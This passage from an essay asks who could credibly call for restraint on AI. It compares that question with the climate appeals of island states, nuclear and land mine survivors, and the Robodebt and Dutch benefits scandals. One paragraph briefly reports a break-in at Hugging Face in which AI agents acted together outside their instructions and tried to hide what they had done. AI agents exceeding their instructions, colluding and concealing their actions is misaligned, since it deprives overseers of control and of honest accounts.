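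AI may be a better subject for a pope than climate, because American opinion on it does not yet follow party lines so closely. Hawley, a Republican, and Durbin, a Democrat, held a joint hearing on AI, but they probably could not have done so on carbon taxes. In 2024 representatives of several faiths met in Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call, a set of ethical principles for AI that the Vatican had launched with Microsoft and IBM in 2020. Because companies were among its original signatories, the Rome Call was unlikely to contain much that they would refuse.

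### A danger without distinct victims

A more general objection applies to anyone who wants to play the islands' role for AI. The islands had moral authority because they stood to lose their land to warming that other countries had caused. If people lost control of a superhuman AI system, the consequences could reach everyone, including those who built it. No group could then say, as Tuvalu can, that others are risking its survival but not their own. An appeal to stop becomes an appeal to self-interest, and in the worst case nobody would survive to give evidence.

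One reply is that the harm will not fall on everyone at once. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases in which automated decisions harmed people who had little power to resist. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and the government had to cancel 400,000 debts. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly required parents to repay child benefits and pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and the government resigned. These systems were far simpler than a frontier model. The Dutch case shows that people whom AI harms early can bring down a cabinet, though the victims in both countries were seeking justice from their own government and did not have to persuade a foreign one.

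The history of disarmament offers another reply. Nuclear war threatens everyone, yet the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, known in Japan as hibakusha, have spoken against it with an authority nobody else has. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima, was a leading voice in the campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. The treaty's preamble mentions the hibakusha. Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs to a mine near the Cambodian border, accepted the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the campaign against land mines.

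The survivors' record resembles the islands'. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban. The mine treaty achieved far more, but mines mainly endanger people who live near them, so it is a weaker comparison for AI, whose dangers everyone shares. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia. Testimony helped create the norms against both weapons, but neither norm has restrained governments that believe their survival depends on the weapon. American and Chinese leaders increasingly talk about AI as something their survival depends on.

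AI has also so far had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Thurlow survived the kind of attack she warned about, though on a smaller scale than a modern war would bring. The bereaved parents have suffered a different kind of harm from the one Hinton and Bengio fear most. The break-in at Hugging Face was much closer to it, since agents acted together outside their instructions and tried to hide what they had done. But the victim was a technology company and nobody died, so the incident produced no witnesses as moving as the parents.

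The objection is weakest in assuming that a moral claim needs a distinct group of victims, since it may be enough that a distinct group of people imposes the risk. A few companies decide how fast to automate AI research, and their owners and staff will collect much of the profit if it goes well, while almost everyone else shares the danger without having been asked. Teachers in Brazil, Barbados and the United States have equally good grounds to complain about this. But no one is the obvious person to make the complaint, as Tuvalu is the obvious country to speak about rising seas, so whoever makes it will need some other reason to be heard, such as an election victory, expert knowledge or a loss of their own.
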